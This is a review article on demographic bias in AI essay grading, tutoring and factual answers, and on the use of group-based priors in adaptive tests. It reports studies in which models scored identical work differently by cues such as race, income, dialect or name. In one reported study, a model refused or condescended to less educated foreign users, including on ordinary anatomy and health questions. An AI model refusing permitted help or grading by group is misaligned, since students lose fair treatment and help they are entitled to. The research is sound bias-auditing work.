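Adamczyk and colleagues advise designers to collect detailed, objective information about students. Their results support giving a model grades and attendance instead of adjectives, but don't show any benefit from adding the demographic label to those records. The control prompts left the label out and so avoided its influence.

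### Grades for the same work

In the best-known grading experiment, from 2023, Melissa Warr, Nicole Oster and Roger Isaac gave ChatGPT identical student writing with different descriptions of the writer. Mishra (2023) describes the experiment in *BAIS*, and a journal published the study in 2024.

Stating the student's race raised scores overall, but Black and White students' scores did not differ significantly. However, students from low-income families or public schools scored lower than affluent students at elite private schools. Mishra sees this as hidden racial bias, because income and school type are correlated with race. It is certainly class bias, but it is harder to tell whether the model was also responding to race, since a model that penalised poverty alone would give the same result.

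Newer models can change their grades in a different way. *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, a paper presented in March 2026, describes a test in which ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 gave scores out of 100 to writing by 652 adolescents. Each text combined three short answers about personal growth. The models scored each text on its own, with the writer's demographics, with a rubric (a list of scoring criteria), and with both the demographics and the rubric.

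Adding demographics raised the average score by 2.22 points, while adding the rubric lowered it by 3.04. With both, the average was 0.50 points above the text-only score, which was not a significant difference. The researchers describe the two effects as offsetting each other, but demographics had a larger effect with the rubric than without it, raising scores by about 3.5 points compared with the rubric alone. The two models also agreed less, with the correlation between their scores falling from 0.76 with the rubric alone to 0.38 with both.

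The researchers call the higher scores "fairness inflation" and suggest that newer models may mark up marginalised students to appear fair. Their results by race fit this explanation poorly, since White students gained 1.73 points and Hispanic students 1.75, while the changes for Black and Asian students were not significant. The models also received each student's details together, so it is impossible to tell which detail raised a score. The entries for income and religion were invented because the original data had none.

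*Feedback or Filtering?*, a companion study, added Gemini 2.5 Pro and compared the models' reasons for their scores. Gemini's scores rose the most when it had the demographics, with an effect size of 1.01, probably about one standard deviation. The models mostly discussed emotional insight when they had no demographics, but focused more on grammar, structure and clarity when they did. This is similar to how GPT-4o's feedback narrowed to corrections when Tan and colleagues labelled a student an English learner. In one case, the model called a student's reference to fan fiction playful in the anonymous version, but off-topic when it had the student's race and religion.

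Even the name in a filename can affect the score a current model gives a text. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four texts from 0 to 10. Each model rated each text 152 times under each of six filenames. On average, "Document_from_Chen" scored at most about 0.05 points below "Document_from_Sergey". But Gemini scored the Chen file 0.24 points higher on a sample exam answer and 0.35 lower on part of a book. The marks ranged only from 2.5 to 6.8, so these differences are larger than they look on a ten-point scale. Four texts can't show how often this happens in schools, but they do show that individual grades can be unfair even when the average difference is small.

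Awards raise a similar problem, because a model may have to choose between students with the same score. In the 2025 paper *Audit-style framework for evaluating bias in large language models*, Baldwin tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with pairs of students who had equal totals on a 20-question maths test. The students had first names common among either Black or White Americans. When GPT-3.5 chose a winner, it picked the student with the Black-associated name 66.5% of the time. GPT-4 did so 51.3% of the time, which was not significantly different from an even split. GPT-4's result rests on only 567 choices from 2,000 prompts, because it usually declined to pick anyone, which may well be the best answer when scores are equal.

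UPchieve, a US nonprofit that provides free online tutoring, found no significant racial differences in the errors its AI maths assessment made. In *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments*, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus estimated students' scores on a standardised maths test from transcripts of their tutoring sessions, and UPchieve compared the estimates with the real scores. The prompt didn't state anyone's race, so any bias would have had to come from the way students wrote.

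This is weak evidence of fairness. UPchieve had 66 suitable sessions, and the published statistics imply that the main tests used only 45 or 46 of them, split among five racial groups. A sample that small could easily miss a substantial bias. UPchieve was also testing a feature it wanted to launch, and later did. However, it was open about these limits and called the results "indicative and inspirational rather than definitive".

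Its list of failures is more informative. The models tended to believe students who said they were bad at maths, whether or not it was true, which could penalise students from cultures that value modesty. They judged qualities such as "professionalism" and "engagement" despite instructions to consider only maths, and they sometimes gave the same session a different score on a second run. They also scored too generously, which can hide bias. In *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, several models gave full marks to maths work with a third of the answers wrong, whether the student seemed rich or poor.

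### Wrong answers and refusals

The standard for factual questions is simpler. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Who's Asking?* that a model may adapt its wording to the person asking, but the facts should stay the same. They asked six models, including Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, factual questions preceded by short self-descriptions, and report that these details can make the answers less reliable.

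*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) measured how accurately models answered users with different levels of education, fluency in English and countries of origin. The researchers tested 2024 versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B on two sets of multiple-choice questions, SciQ (1,000 science exam questions) and TruthfulQA (817 questions that often target common misconceptions). Before each question, the model received a short first-person biography of the user, or no biography in the control condition.

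The table shows the percentage of correct answers on SciQ. Within each country, the two biographies had the same hobbies and nearly the same wording, but different levels of education.

| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| Highly educated, US | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| Less educated, US | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Highly educated, Iran | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
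| Less educated, Iran | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 percentage points for the less educated user from Iran, far more than either trait alone would suggest. On TruthfulQA, it fell from 78% to 66% for the same user. GPT-4 showed no significant differences here, but its SciQ score fell by two to three points with another set of biographies of less educated users from the US, Iran and China.

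Llama's results are harder to interpret. On SciQ, it did worse for the highly educated American than for the less educated one, so low education can't explain the whole drop. The added paragraph of irrelevant text may have lowered its accuracy, although biographies adapted from those of real PhD students didn't have that effect. On TruthfulQA, Llama usually did better with a biography than without one.

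The evidence on English fluency is more consistent, at least on TruthfulQA, where all three models were significantly less accurate for non-native speakers. Claude and Llama showed a similar drop on SciQ, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues used a looser significance threshold than usual there (p < 0.1).

Some of the lost accuracy came from refusals, which the researchers did not count as correct. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users and in less than 1% of those to highly educated users. Claude also withheld answers on anatomy, nuclear power and women's health from less educated users from Iran or Russia, but answered the same questions for others. A student in the affected group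 who was revising for a biology exam could therefore be refused help with anatomy.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that human ratings used in training may have rewarded answers that matched what less expert raters already believed, or encouraged models to withhold information that might mislead someone. They tested neither explanation. The user biographies in their study were also extreme. For the education and language comparisons, they asked GPT-4 to portray someone "very uneducated", sometimes adding "and speaks poor English". A school record with an English-learner label is a much weaker cue, so the drop in accuracy for a real student could be considerably smaller.

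## If background details are left out, does the model infer them anyway?

The simplest remedy for these effects is to delete the demographic fields. In the example prompt at the start, the school would send only the assignment and the essay, without the lines about English-learner status and family income. But the essay may still reveal that information through a name, non-native phrasing or a mention of a parent's night shifts.

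Whether these leftover hints do any harm depends on whether a model can infer the attribute when asked, whether it does so without being asked, and whether its output changes. These are easy to confuse. A model might be able to recognise an English learner's writing but not use this when grading. It could also take marks off for missing articles without inferring anything about the writer.

### Guesses about who wrote an essay

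The best test of whether a model infers students' background from their schoolwork comes from Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*. They had GPT-4o read 5,592 argumentative essays by US students in grades 6 to 12 and guess each writer's gender and first language, or answer "uncertain". The ranges below cover six essay topics.

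| Attribute | Essays on which GPT-4o ventured a guess | Guesses that were right |
|---|---|---|
| First language (English or another) | 97–99.8% | 75–87% |
| Gender | 4–13% | 86–96% |

GPT-4o's accuracy on language background overstates its ability to infer it, because about 90% of the writers were native speakers. Always answering "native" would have been more accurate than GPT-4o on five of the six topics. On the sixth, distance learning, a quarter of the writers were non-native and GPT-4o was right 86% of the time.

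GPT-4o's wrong guesses could matter as much as its correct ones. Only 26 of the 875 students who wrote about summer projects were non-native speakers. The published accuracy implies that more than four in five of the students GPT-4o called non-native on that topic were native speakers. A tutor that acted on these guesses would mostly be adjusting its teaching for the wrong students.

Gender was the opposite case. The essays were split almost evenly between boys and girls, so the accuracy is far above chance, but it covers only the roughly 450 essays for which GPT-4o guessed a gender. GPT-4o may have found few clues in the rest, or its training may have discouraged it from guessing. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

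In separate sessions, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o score the same essays from 1 to 6 and compared its scores with those of trained human raters. Among students whose first language GPT-4o had guessed correctly, its average error was 0.21 points larger for non-native speakers than for native speakers. Among the other students, its average error was 0.04 points smaller for non-native speakers. The researchers conclude that the model's scoring is more biased when it recognises a student's language background.

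That doesn't show that recognition causes the bias. The non-native writers GPT-4o recognised probably had the most noticeable non-native phrasing, which could make an essay harder to score even if the model inferred nothing about its author. Nothing in the experiment shows that GPT-4o inferred writers' backgrounds while scoring. The pattern also reversed on one topic, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the scores with larger errors were too low or too high. For gender, the differences in scoring were mostly negligible.

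### Inferences nobody asked for

Inferences that a model makes without being asked are harder to detect. One method uses a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict an attribute from the numbers inside the model as it processes a text. In 2024, Chen and colleagues used probes to predict users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from conversations with Llama-2-Chat-13B. The probes scored 0.91 to 0.98, which seemed to show that the model builds an internal picture of its user.

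*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) casts doubt on that reading. A much simpler program that used only the frequencies of words and short letter sequences in the users' messages also scored 0.91 to 0.98. The probes that Chen and colleagues applied at the end of a user's message, without first asking the model about the user, did worse than this program on all four attributes. A successful probe may therefore show only that the user's wording reveals these attributes. Language models also played the users in these conversations, which probably contained more obvious clues than real ones.

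A model can also detect a writing style without connecting it to a person. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a probe of the small model Llama-3.2-3B distinguished writing with features associated with women from writing with features associated with men 98.8% of the time. The gender of the name signed at the end was much harder to detect.

Models do much worse with real conversations. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a strong open-weight model, to infer seven user attributes from 7,481 conversations. It did better than always guessing the largest group on only two, gender and English proficiency. On education, it did far worse.

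None of this rules out an effect on the output. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues tested inference and output separately in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026). They added cues about race to requests for medical, salary and legal advice, then asked the models to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the cue was meant to suggest a Black user.

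| Cue | LLaMA-3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race stated outright | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| African American English | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
| First name (three lists of names) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | Almost never |
| Earlier conversation | Under 2% | Under 2% | Under 2% |

OLMo-2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed any other model's. Depending on the task, its average outcome for the dialect version was 4% higher, 8% higher or 8% lower than for the same request in standard English. Wording alone can evidently change how a model treats a user. Inference seems to matter too, since the race a model inferred helped predict its answers in seven of the nine model-task combinations. These were requests for advice rather than schoolwork, so the percentages may not apply to a tutor.

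### Names without labels

Names are the most common substitute for labels in bias tests, and they often stay in the prompt after a school removes the demographic fields. Tan and colleagues repeated their essay-feedback experiment with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily instead of descriptions. Names associated with Black students led to more words from the "Black" list. Girls' names and names associated with minority students also led to slightly more of the language that the models had used for students described as unmotivated or as having a learning disability. These effects were often noisy, and they were smaller and less consistent than those of explicit labels.

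Zhao and colleagues also ran their tutoring conversations with only the student's name. LLaMA-3.1-8B was the most even-handed tutor when given labels, but its average effect reached 0.205 in physics when the names differed in both gender and ethnicity. That is far more than chance would produce with 500 questions. Names affected GPT-5-mini less than labels did. Across all five tutors, the average effect of names was about 0.14 in physics and 0.07 in maths and chemistry.

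The names implied a student's ethnicity but the labels never stated it, so the two are not directly comparable. LLaMA may have reacted more strongly to the names because of the ethnicity they implied, in which case it would also have reacted to a label stating ethnicity. The experiment used only four names (Michael, Jessica, Wei and Ji-Yoon), one for each combination of gender and ethnicity, so a response to Asian girls in general can't be separated from a response to the name Ji-Yoon. None of the names was typical of Black or Hispanic students.

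Tonneau and colleagues avoided that problem by taking 50 names for each combination of race and gender from each of three lists. They usually found little or no average difference between Black and White names. But averages can hide differences in individual cases, as Popov's filename experiment showed with grades. Few grading tasks need a student's name, and removing it is easy, so there is little reason to leave it in.

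### Cues inside the work

Background details are harder to remove from a student's work. In an early demonstration, *GenAI is Racist. Period*, Mishra, Warr and Oster (2024) gave five models two versions of a short essay about preparing to learn. The versions differed only in whether the student warmed up with "rap" or "classical" music. GPT-4 Turbo gave the rap version an average of 77.2 out of 100 and the classical version 79.0. The other four models also scored the classical version slightly higher, but not significantly so. Claude Opus wrote its feedback on the rap version almost a full grade level lower than its feedback on the classical version. These models are now outdated, and the experiment used a single essay, but it started a series of similar tests.

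*Dollar General or Whole Foods?* is a 2026 conference paper on maths grading. The researcher wrote two samples of maths work with the same problems and mistakes. One mentioned a Tesla, violin recitals and a family that shopped at Whole Foods. The other mentioned a pickup truck, quinceañeras and a family that shopped at Dollar General, a discount chain. Eight models graded each sample 30 times.

Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the poorer student's work about 10 points lower, and GPT-4 Turbo scored it about 2 points lower. GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference. The other five models gave both samples full marks despite the errors, so they could not have shown a bias against either student.

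The ten-point gap in maths is alarming, but it comes from one pair of samples. Quinceañeras suggest a Latin American family as well as a modest income, so the result may reflect ethnicity as much as class. The published example also gives the richer student's answer as $23.03 and the poorer student's as $23.0. If the models received those same figures, and the difference isn't a misprint in the paper, a strict grader would have had a reason to take off marks.

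Dialect had less effect on maths scores. *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems* (Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 394 real answers, mostly from schools in the southern United States. Each contained a feature of African American English, such as "they is" or "I done it this way". Changing only that feature to standard English altered the score by an average of 0.02 points on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not significant.

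This is reassuring only about small changes. Most of the "standard" versions still contained other dialect features or typing mistakes, so GPT-4o was often comparing one non-standard answer with another. When the researchers told GPT-4o not to penalise the dialect, scores rose by 0.34 points for the original answers and 0.26 for the edited ones. They suggest that part of this rise reflects a hidden penalty for dialect. However, the new prompt also no longer required a complete explanation for a top score, which could have raised the scores by itself.

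Essays seem more vulnerable than maths. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 answers in standard academic English, then rewrote each one with mistakes, in informal language and with non-native phrasing. They told two models to grade only the content and ignore grammar and style. The table shows how many points out of 10 the rewritten essays lost on average.

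| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Scores for maths and programming barely changed. A model can check whether x equals 4 however the student words the answer, but the quality of an argument is harder to separate from its wording. This also weakens the experiment, because a slangy rewrite may make an argument less precise, and no human graded the rewritten essays to check that they were equally good. With only 20 essays, the exact penalties are uncertain, but the direction was the same in all six cases.

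Gendered words in an essay can also affect a model's feedback more than a stated gender does. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, replaced male words in 300 essays with female ones, so that "he" became "she" and "cowboys" became "cowgirls". The feedback from all six models shifted significantly in meaning. Replacing female words with male ones in another 300 essays had no clear effect. When the researchers left the essays unchanged and stated the writer's gender in the prompt, the feedback shifted only for GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B.

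This is weak evidence that the models inferred the writer's gender. The swapped words often described someone other than the writer, such as a friend who wanted to be a cowboy. Du and colleagues turned each comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated the distance between the two lists. A comment that quotes "she" instead of "he" from the essay would increase that distance even if the advice were identical. But that doesn't easily explain why the effect appeared in only one direction, so the advice may also have differed.

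### How far deletion helps

Deleting the label removes the strongest cue in most of these tests. The most useful comparison comes from Tan and colleagues, who had data on the real characteristics of the students who wrote the essays. A label in the prompt often affected the wording of the feedback about ten times as much as the student's real characteristics did. A school that stopped sending labels to those four models would probably avoid most of the stereotyped language, even though the essays still contain clues about the students.

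The main exceptions are cases where a name, a dialect or words in an essay affected a model's output more than a stated attribute did. Schools can remove a name automatically, but removing a dialect means rewriting the student's work, and a tool that gives feedback on writing needs the original. Needs such as large print should stay in the prompt, without the disability label.

A model's advice can differ between groups even if it is not given background details and does not infer them. Neplenbroek and colleagues placed questions about salaries, benefits and other matters after real conversations on unrelated topics. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than any fact about the user. Conversations about job hunting led to lower salary suggestions. Younger users were more likely to have these conversations, so they received slightly lower suggestions on average,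 without the model having to infer their age. Gaps between groups were small, at most $571 in salary, compared with up to $20,000 between individual conversations. An AI tutor that uses earlier chats could produce the same kind of gap between students whose interests differ, but nobody has measured this in schoolwork.

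## What happens when background data set the starting point of an adaptive test?

Adaptive tests are easier to analyse than language models because they follow a statistical formula. Anyone who has the formula can calculate how much a student's group would change the score, whereas researchers need experiments to find out how a label such as "low-income" changes a language model's feedback.

Adaptive testing predates computers. *Elements of Adaptive Testing* (van der Linden and Glas, 2010) compares it to an oral exam, in which a good examiner adjusts the questions to the candidate. It gives as an early example an intelligence test from 1905, whose questions were chosen to fit a running estimate of the person's mental age. The US military had a computerised adaptive aptitude test in the mid-1980s, and the American nursing licence exam and the GRE, a test for graduate school, followed. An oral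 examiner may also form an impression of the candidate before the first question, perhaps from their accent, and background data can similarly give a computerised test an initial estimate of the candidate's ability.

### From answers to an ability estimate

Most adaptive tests use item response theory, a family of statistical models that link a student's ability and a question's characteristics to the chance of a right answer. The simplest is the Rasch model. It gives each student one number, the ability θ, and each question one number, the difficulty b, on the same scale:

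P(right answer) = e^(θ − b) ÷ (1 + e^(θ − b))

The scale usually has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so most students fall between −2 and 2. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a right answer | Information from the question |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0.10 |
| −1 | 27% | 0.20 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 |

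The last column shows how much information one answer gives about the student's ability. In the Rasch model, this is the chance of a right answer multiplied by the chance of a wrong one. A question adds the most information when the student has even odds of getting it right, and little when the student will almost certainly get it right. The information from a whole test is the sum of the information from its questions. More elaborate models add a number for how sharply a question separates stronger students from weaker ones, and sometimes another for guessing.

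Morrison (2017), in *Impact of Composite Population Priors on Computer Adaptive Test Proficiency Estimates*, a doctoral thesis in psychology, sets out the usual procedure, which runs roughly like this:

1. The program starts from a prior, a bell curve that represents what it assumes about the student's ability before any answers. A common choice has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for everyone.
2. It picks the question that would give the most information at the current ability estimate. In the Rasch model, this is the question whose difficulty is closest to the estimate.
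3. After the answer, it updates the estimate. One common method goes through a range of possible abilities, multiplies the prior's weight for each by the probability of the student's answers at that ability, and takes the average under the new weights.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until it reaches a set number of questions, a time limit or a target for precision.
5. It calculates the final score, using either the same prior or a different one.

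An adaptive test is hard to run without a prior, meaning a starting assumption about the student's ability. If a student has answered every question correctly so far, a higher ability always fits the answers better, so the estimate has no upper limit. If every answer has been wrong, it has no lower limit. Every student is in one of these two situations after the first question. The practical choice is therefore whether to use the same prior for everyone or different priors for different students.

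### Where background data can enter

A test maker can build an individual prior by fitting a regression to data from earlier students. The regression predicts ability from background variables such as an earlier test score, the parents' education or demographic group. The student's predicted ability becomes the mean of the prior, and the regression's residual variance becomes the prior's variance.

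Wim van der Linden showed in 1999 how to use such a prediction as the starting value of an adaptive test. According to Morrison, his example came from a Dutch aptitude battery, where the score on one test helped set the starting point for another. Matteucci and Veldkamp (2013), in *On the Use of MCMC CAT with Empirical Prior Information*, compared three versions of a simulated test: one with the same prior for everyone, one that used background data only for the starting value, and one that used them at every step, including the final score.

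With ten questions, the full version came closest to the true abilities, followed by the start-only version and then the standard one. The gains were largest for very strong and very weak test takers, whose abilities are far from the standard starting point in the middle. With 20 questions, the standard version was about as accurate as the full one. Matteucci and Veldkamp then used data from a personnel selection test to simulate an adaptive number-series test for 660 real people, with each person's score on a different kind of puzzle as the predictor. The full version reached the required precision with fewer questions at the low and high ends of the scale, but made little difference in the middle.

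These results come from two fairly good predictors, neither of which was a demographic attribute. The invented predictor in the simulations would explain about 60% of the differences in ability if it had the usual variance of 1, and the puzzle score about a quarter.

Mislevy (1986), in *Exploiting Auxiliary Information About Examinees in the Estimation of Item Parameters*, expresses the value of background variables as the number of extra questions that would give the same gain in precision. In his standard case, four well-matched questions give one unit of information, as in the Rasch model above. Variables that explain 10 to 40% of the differences in ability are then worth roughly one to three extra questions, though his formula gives a little less than half a question at 10% and 2.7 at 40%. His abstract mentions two to six, which fits what he says about questions that separate students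 less sharply.

Mislevy wanted to estimate the difficulty of questions, not score students, but the comparison applies to both because it measures information about ability. The variables he considered included age, courses taken and years of schooling, so demographic attributes alone may provide less information.

Teaching programs have a similar problem with new students. *An explanatory item response theory method for alleviating the cold-start problem* describes it for learning systems that update their estimate of a student's ability as the student works. These systems usually have many sessions to correct a bad starting estimate, whereas an exam may have only half an hour.

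### Equal answers, unequal scores

Two invented students, Ana and Ben, illustrate the effect of a group prior. Their answers are equally good and, taken alone, suggest an ability of 0.6 for each. The program sets the mean of each student's prior to the average ability of the student's group, which is +0.25 for Ana and −0.25 for Ben. Both priors have a variance of 1.

The program in effect takes a weighted average of the prior mean and the evidence from the answers. The weight of the prior is its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance, and the weight of the answers is their information:

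estimate = (prior mean × prior precision + evidence × information) ÷ (prior precision + information)

Eight well-matched questions give information of about 2. Ana's estimate is then (0.25 + 1.2) ÷ 3, or 0.48, and Ben's is (−0.25 + 1.2) ÷ 3, or 0.32. If the pass mark is 0.4, Ana passes and Ben fails.

| Well-matched questions | Information | Ana's estimate | Ben's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
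| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.05 |

When the two priors have the same variance, the general rule is:

gap in estimates = gap in prior means × prior precision ÷ (prior precision + information)

This is an approximation, because it treats the evidence from the answers as a bell curve, but it shows why the problem is worst in short tests. In the Rasch model, if Ana and Ben answer the same questions, Ana's prior gives her an advantage of about half a right answer, however long the test is. That matters a good deal in a test of eight questions but very little in a test of 40.

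### What scoring by answers alone leaves in place

Matteucci and Veldkamp expect that people would not accept the use of background data in scoring high-stakes tests such as admissions exams. They suggest using the data only for the starting value, or at every step except the final estimate. Either approach would stop the prior from pulling Ben's final score towards his group's average, but the prior would still influence which questions he got, and possibly how many.

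Ben starts with an easier question than Ana. This doesn't lower his score by itself, because the scoring accounts for difficulty and a few right answers will bring him harder questions. But it does make his score somewhat less precise. Suppose Ana and Ben both have a true ability of 2, far above either group's average. Ana's first question gives information of 0.13 and Ben's gives 0.09, about a third less. The strongest students in the group with the lower average therefore get the most questions that reveal little about their ability, although this problem shrinks as their estimates rise.

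If the program counts the prior towards its precision target, a narrower prior shortens the test. With a precision target of 10, a student whose prior has a variance of 1 needs about 36 well-matched questions, while a variance of 0.5 reduces this to about 32. A group whose past scores were close together would then get shorter tests than a group whose scores were widely spread.

The starting point can also affect when a test ends, which is more worrying. Some pass/fail tests stop as soon as the likely range for the student's ability lies entirely on one side of the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 1 and, after about eight questions, Ana's and Ben's answers both give an estimate of −0.3. Because their background data gave them different starting points, the 95% range reaches up to 1.01 for Ana and 0.85 for Ben. Ana gets more questions and could still pass, but Ben's test ends and he fails.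 Recalculating his score from his answers alone wouldn't give him the chance to answer more questions.

To remove all these effects, a test maker would have to leave group membership out of the prior. Ana and Ben would then start at the same point and get the same first question, or one from the same set.

### Simulations of group priors

Morrison found no earlier study that directly tested priors based on group membership, so he or she simulated them. The simulated population had a majority and a minority group. Most of the minority group came from a distribution with a low average, but a fifth came from the same distribution as the majority.

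| Simulated group | Share of population | True average | Population prior | Group prior | Subgroup prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 70% | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minority, lower part | 24% | −0.5 | 0.26 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Minority, higher part | 6% | 0.5 | 0.26 | −0.3 | 0.5 |

The last three columns show the mean of the prior under each approach. Morrison ran adaptive and fixed tests of 15 and 30 questions, repeating each one 100 times with 3,000 simulated students. The final score used either the same prior as the rest of the test or a nearly flat one, which made the score depend mostly on the student's answers.

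The subgroup prior worked best overall, as expected, but no real test maker could use it. Choosing the right prior for a minority student would require knowing in advance whether the student belonged to the higher-ability part of the group, which is what the test is meant to measure. Of the two realistic options, the group prior was better for the majority and for the lower-ability part of the minority, but worse for the higher-ability part, whose abilities it underestimated.

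The group prior helped 94% of the simulated population and hurt 6%. Those 6% were the students from the minority group who matched the majority, and a selection test that marks them down fails at one of its most important purposes. Morrison recommends a single population prior, even when a test maker knows the group averages, and argues that legal and political problems outweigh any gain in measurement. The thesis leaves open a use for group priors in regular classroom tests, but a teacher usually has each student's earlier results, which should make the group average largely redundant.

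The group prior improved accuracy only slightly. In the fixed tests with the more elaborate of two models, the typical error (root mean square error) was 0.339 with the group prior and 0.350 with the population prior, a difference of 3%. In the adaptive tests, leaving the prior out of the final score increased the error only slightly. Under the Rasch model, the typical error rose from 0.484 to 0.496 with 15 questions and from 0.359 to 0.360 with 30, averaged over the three kinds of prior.

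The nearly flat prior reduced the bias but did not remove it. In the adaptive Rasch tests, the average underestimate for the higher part of the minority fell from 0.059 to 0.034, and the average overestimate for the lower part fell from 0.081 to 0.050. The remaining bias may come partly from the choice of questions and partly from the nearly flat prior itself, since Morrison centred its range on the mean of the original prior.

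The results seem to understate the influence of priors. In the 15-question adaptive Rasch tests, the program's standard error averaged 0.33, but the actual error was 0.49. The scoring apparently treated the answers as more informative than they were, which would have left too little weight for the prior. Morrison used only fixed-length tests, so the simulations don't show how priors affect early stopping. Morrison also did not examine how the biases would change decisions such as passing or failing a student.

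### Should equal answers earn equal scores?

The argument that group priors improve accuracy is stronger than it may sound. Mislevy gives the example of someone who answers two hard maths questions correctly. Based on those answers alone, the estimate of their ability would be infinitely high. A general prior might bring it down to a range of 1.5 to 3.5, and knowing that the person studied calculus at college might narrow it to 2.7 to 3.7. Few people would object to that as a guess about someone's maths ability.

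The same logic applies to Ana and Ben. A short test involves luck, so some students whose answers point to 0.6 are weaker students who were lucky. If the group averages are correct, there are more of these in Ben's group. Among students with answers like these, those from Ana's group have an average ability of 0.48, and those from Ben's group 0.32. A common prior would give everyone about 0.41, which is too low on average for the students from Ana's group and too high for those from Ben's. Someone who only wants to minimise the average error should use the group priors.

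The objection is that Ben did as well as Ana but gets a lower score because of how other people in his group performed on earlier tests, and nothing he does in the exam can change that. If their scores decide who gets into an advanced class, the group prior may also help preserve the difference between groups that it relies on, because students from Ben's group will get fewer places and less advanced teaching.

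The main American testing standards tend to support the objection. Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025), in *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, quote the 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which requires scores to have "the same meaning for all individuals in the intended population". A student from Ben's group needs better answers to get a score of 0.48, though a defender of group priors could reply that the score still means the same for everyone, because it is the best available guess of a student's ability. Under the Standards, test makers should also minimise score differences that come from anything other than the knowledge or skill being tested, such as a student's ethnicity or family income in an algebra test.

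Much of the dispute is about what a score is for. If a tutoring program uses the score only as a private estimate for choosing the next exercise, it can reasonably draw on any information that makes the estimate more accurate. An exam score, though, is supposed to reflect what the student showed. When group averages differ and the test is short, no choice of prior satisfies both aims.

The accuracy argument is weak in practice because group membership adds so little accuracy. If Ana's and Ben's groups are equally large, membership explains only about 6% of the differences in ability. By Mislevy's method, that adds about as much accuracy as a quarter of one question. Even if the gap between the averages were twice as wide, a full standard deviation, group membership would add less than one question's worth, so a test maker could gain more by adding a single question to everyone's test.

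Morrison reports that on the 2015 SAT, a US college admissions test, the average maths scores of the highest- and lowest-scoring ethnic groups were 170 points apart. These averages do not explain the gap, and a prior built from them would carry the effects of unequal schooling into each new student's score. Group averages also go out of date, for instance when a district improves its teaching, which would make the prior inaccurate even as a starting guess.

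A student's own earlier score is a better candidate for a prior than a demographic attribute, because it usually predicts ability better and reflects the student's own work. It can still penalise someone who has improved a lot since the last test, so there is a good case for using it to choose the early questions but leaving it out of an exam's final score.

None of this is a reason to avoid using information about students' needs, such as a need for large print. Rodriguez and Thurlow emphasise that a fair test gives every student an unobstructed chance to show what they know, and the program can score a large-print test the same way as any other.

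### Simulated students with names

Background data can also help test makers estimate how hard questions are, which they normally do by trying the questions on real students. In *The Role of Collateral Information about Examinees in Item Parameter Estimation*, Mislevy and Sheehan (1989) examined when these estimates require facts about the students. According to Morrison, they mainly concluded that test makers who use a fact such as grade level to decide who gets which questions must also use it when estimating difficulty, or the estimates will be unreliable. Using background data this way doesn't require a different prior for anyone who later takes the test.

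In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) used ten openly available language models to simulate students at four levels of skill. The models answered 631 multiple-choice maths questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US government survey of school achievement. The researchers compared the share of right answers with the share among real students, and fitted a Rasch model to the simulated answers to estimate each question's difficulty.

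In one part of the study, the researchers varied how they identified the simulated students. They used 48 first names, spread evenly across two genders and four racial or ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White). The table shows the correlation between simulated and real success rates, where 1 would be a perfect match, for classes of 50 students simulated with the model Gemma-2-9b.

| How the prompt identified students | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
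|---|---|---|---|
| No identifier | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Random ID codes | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| One name for the whole class | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Diverse names | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

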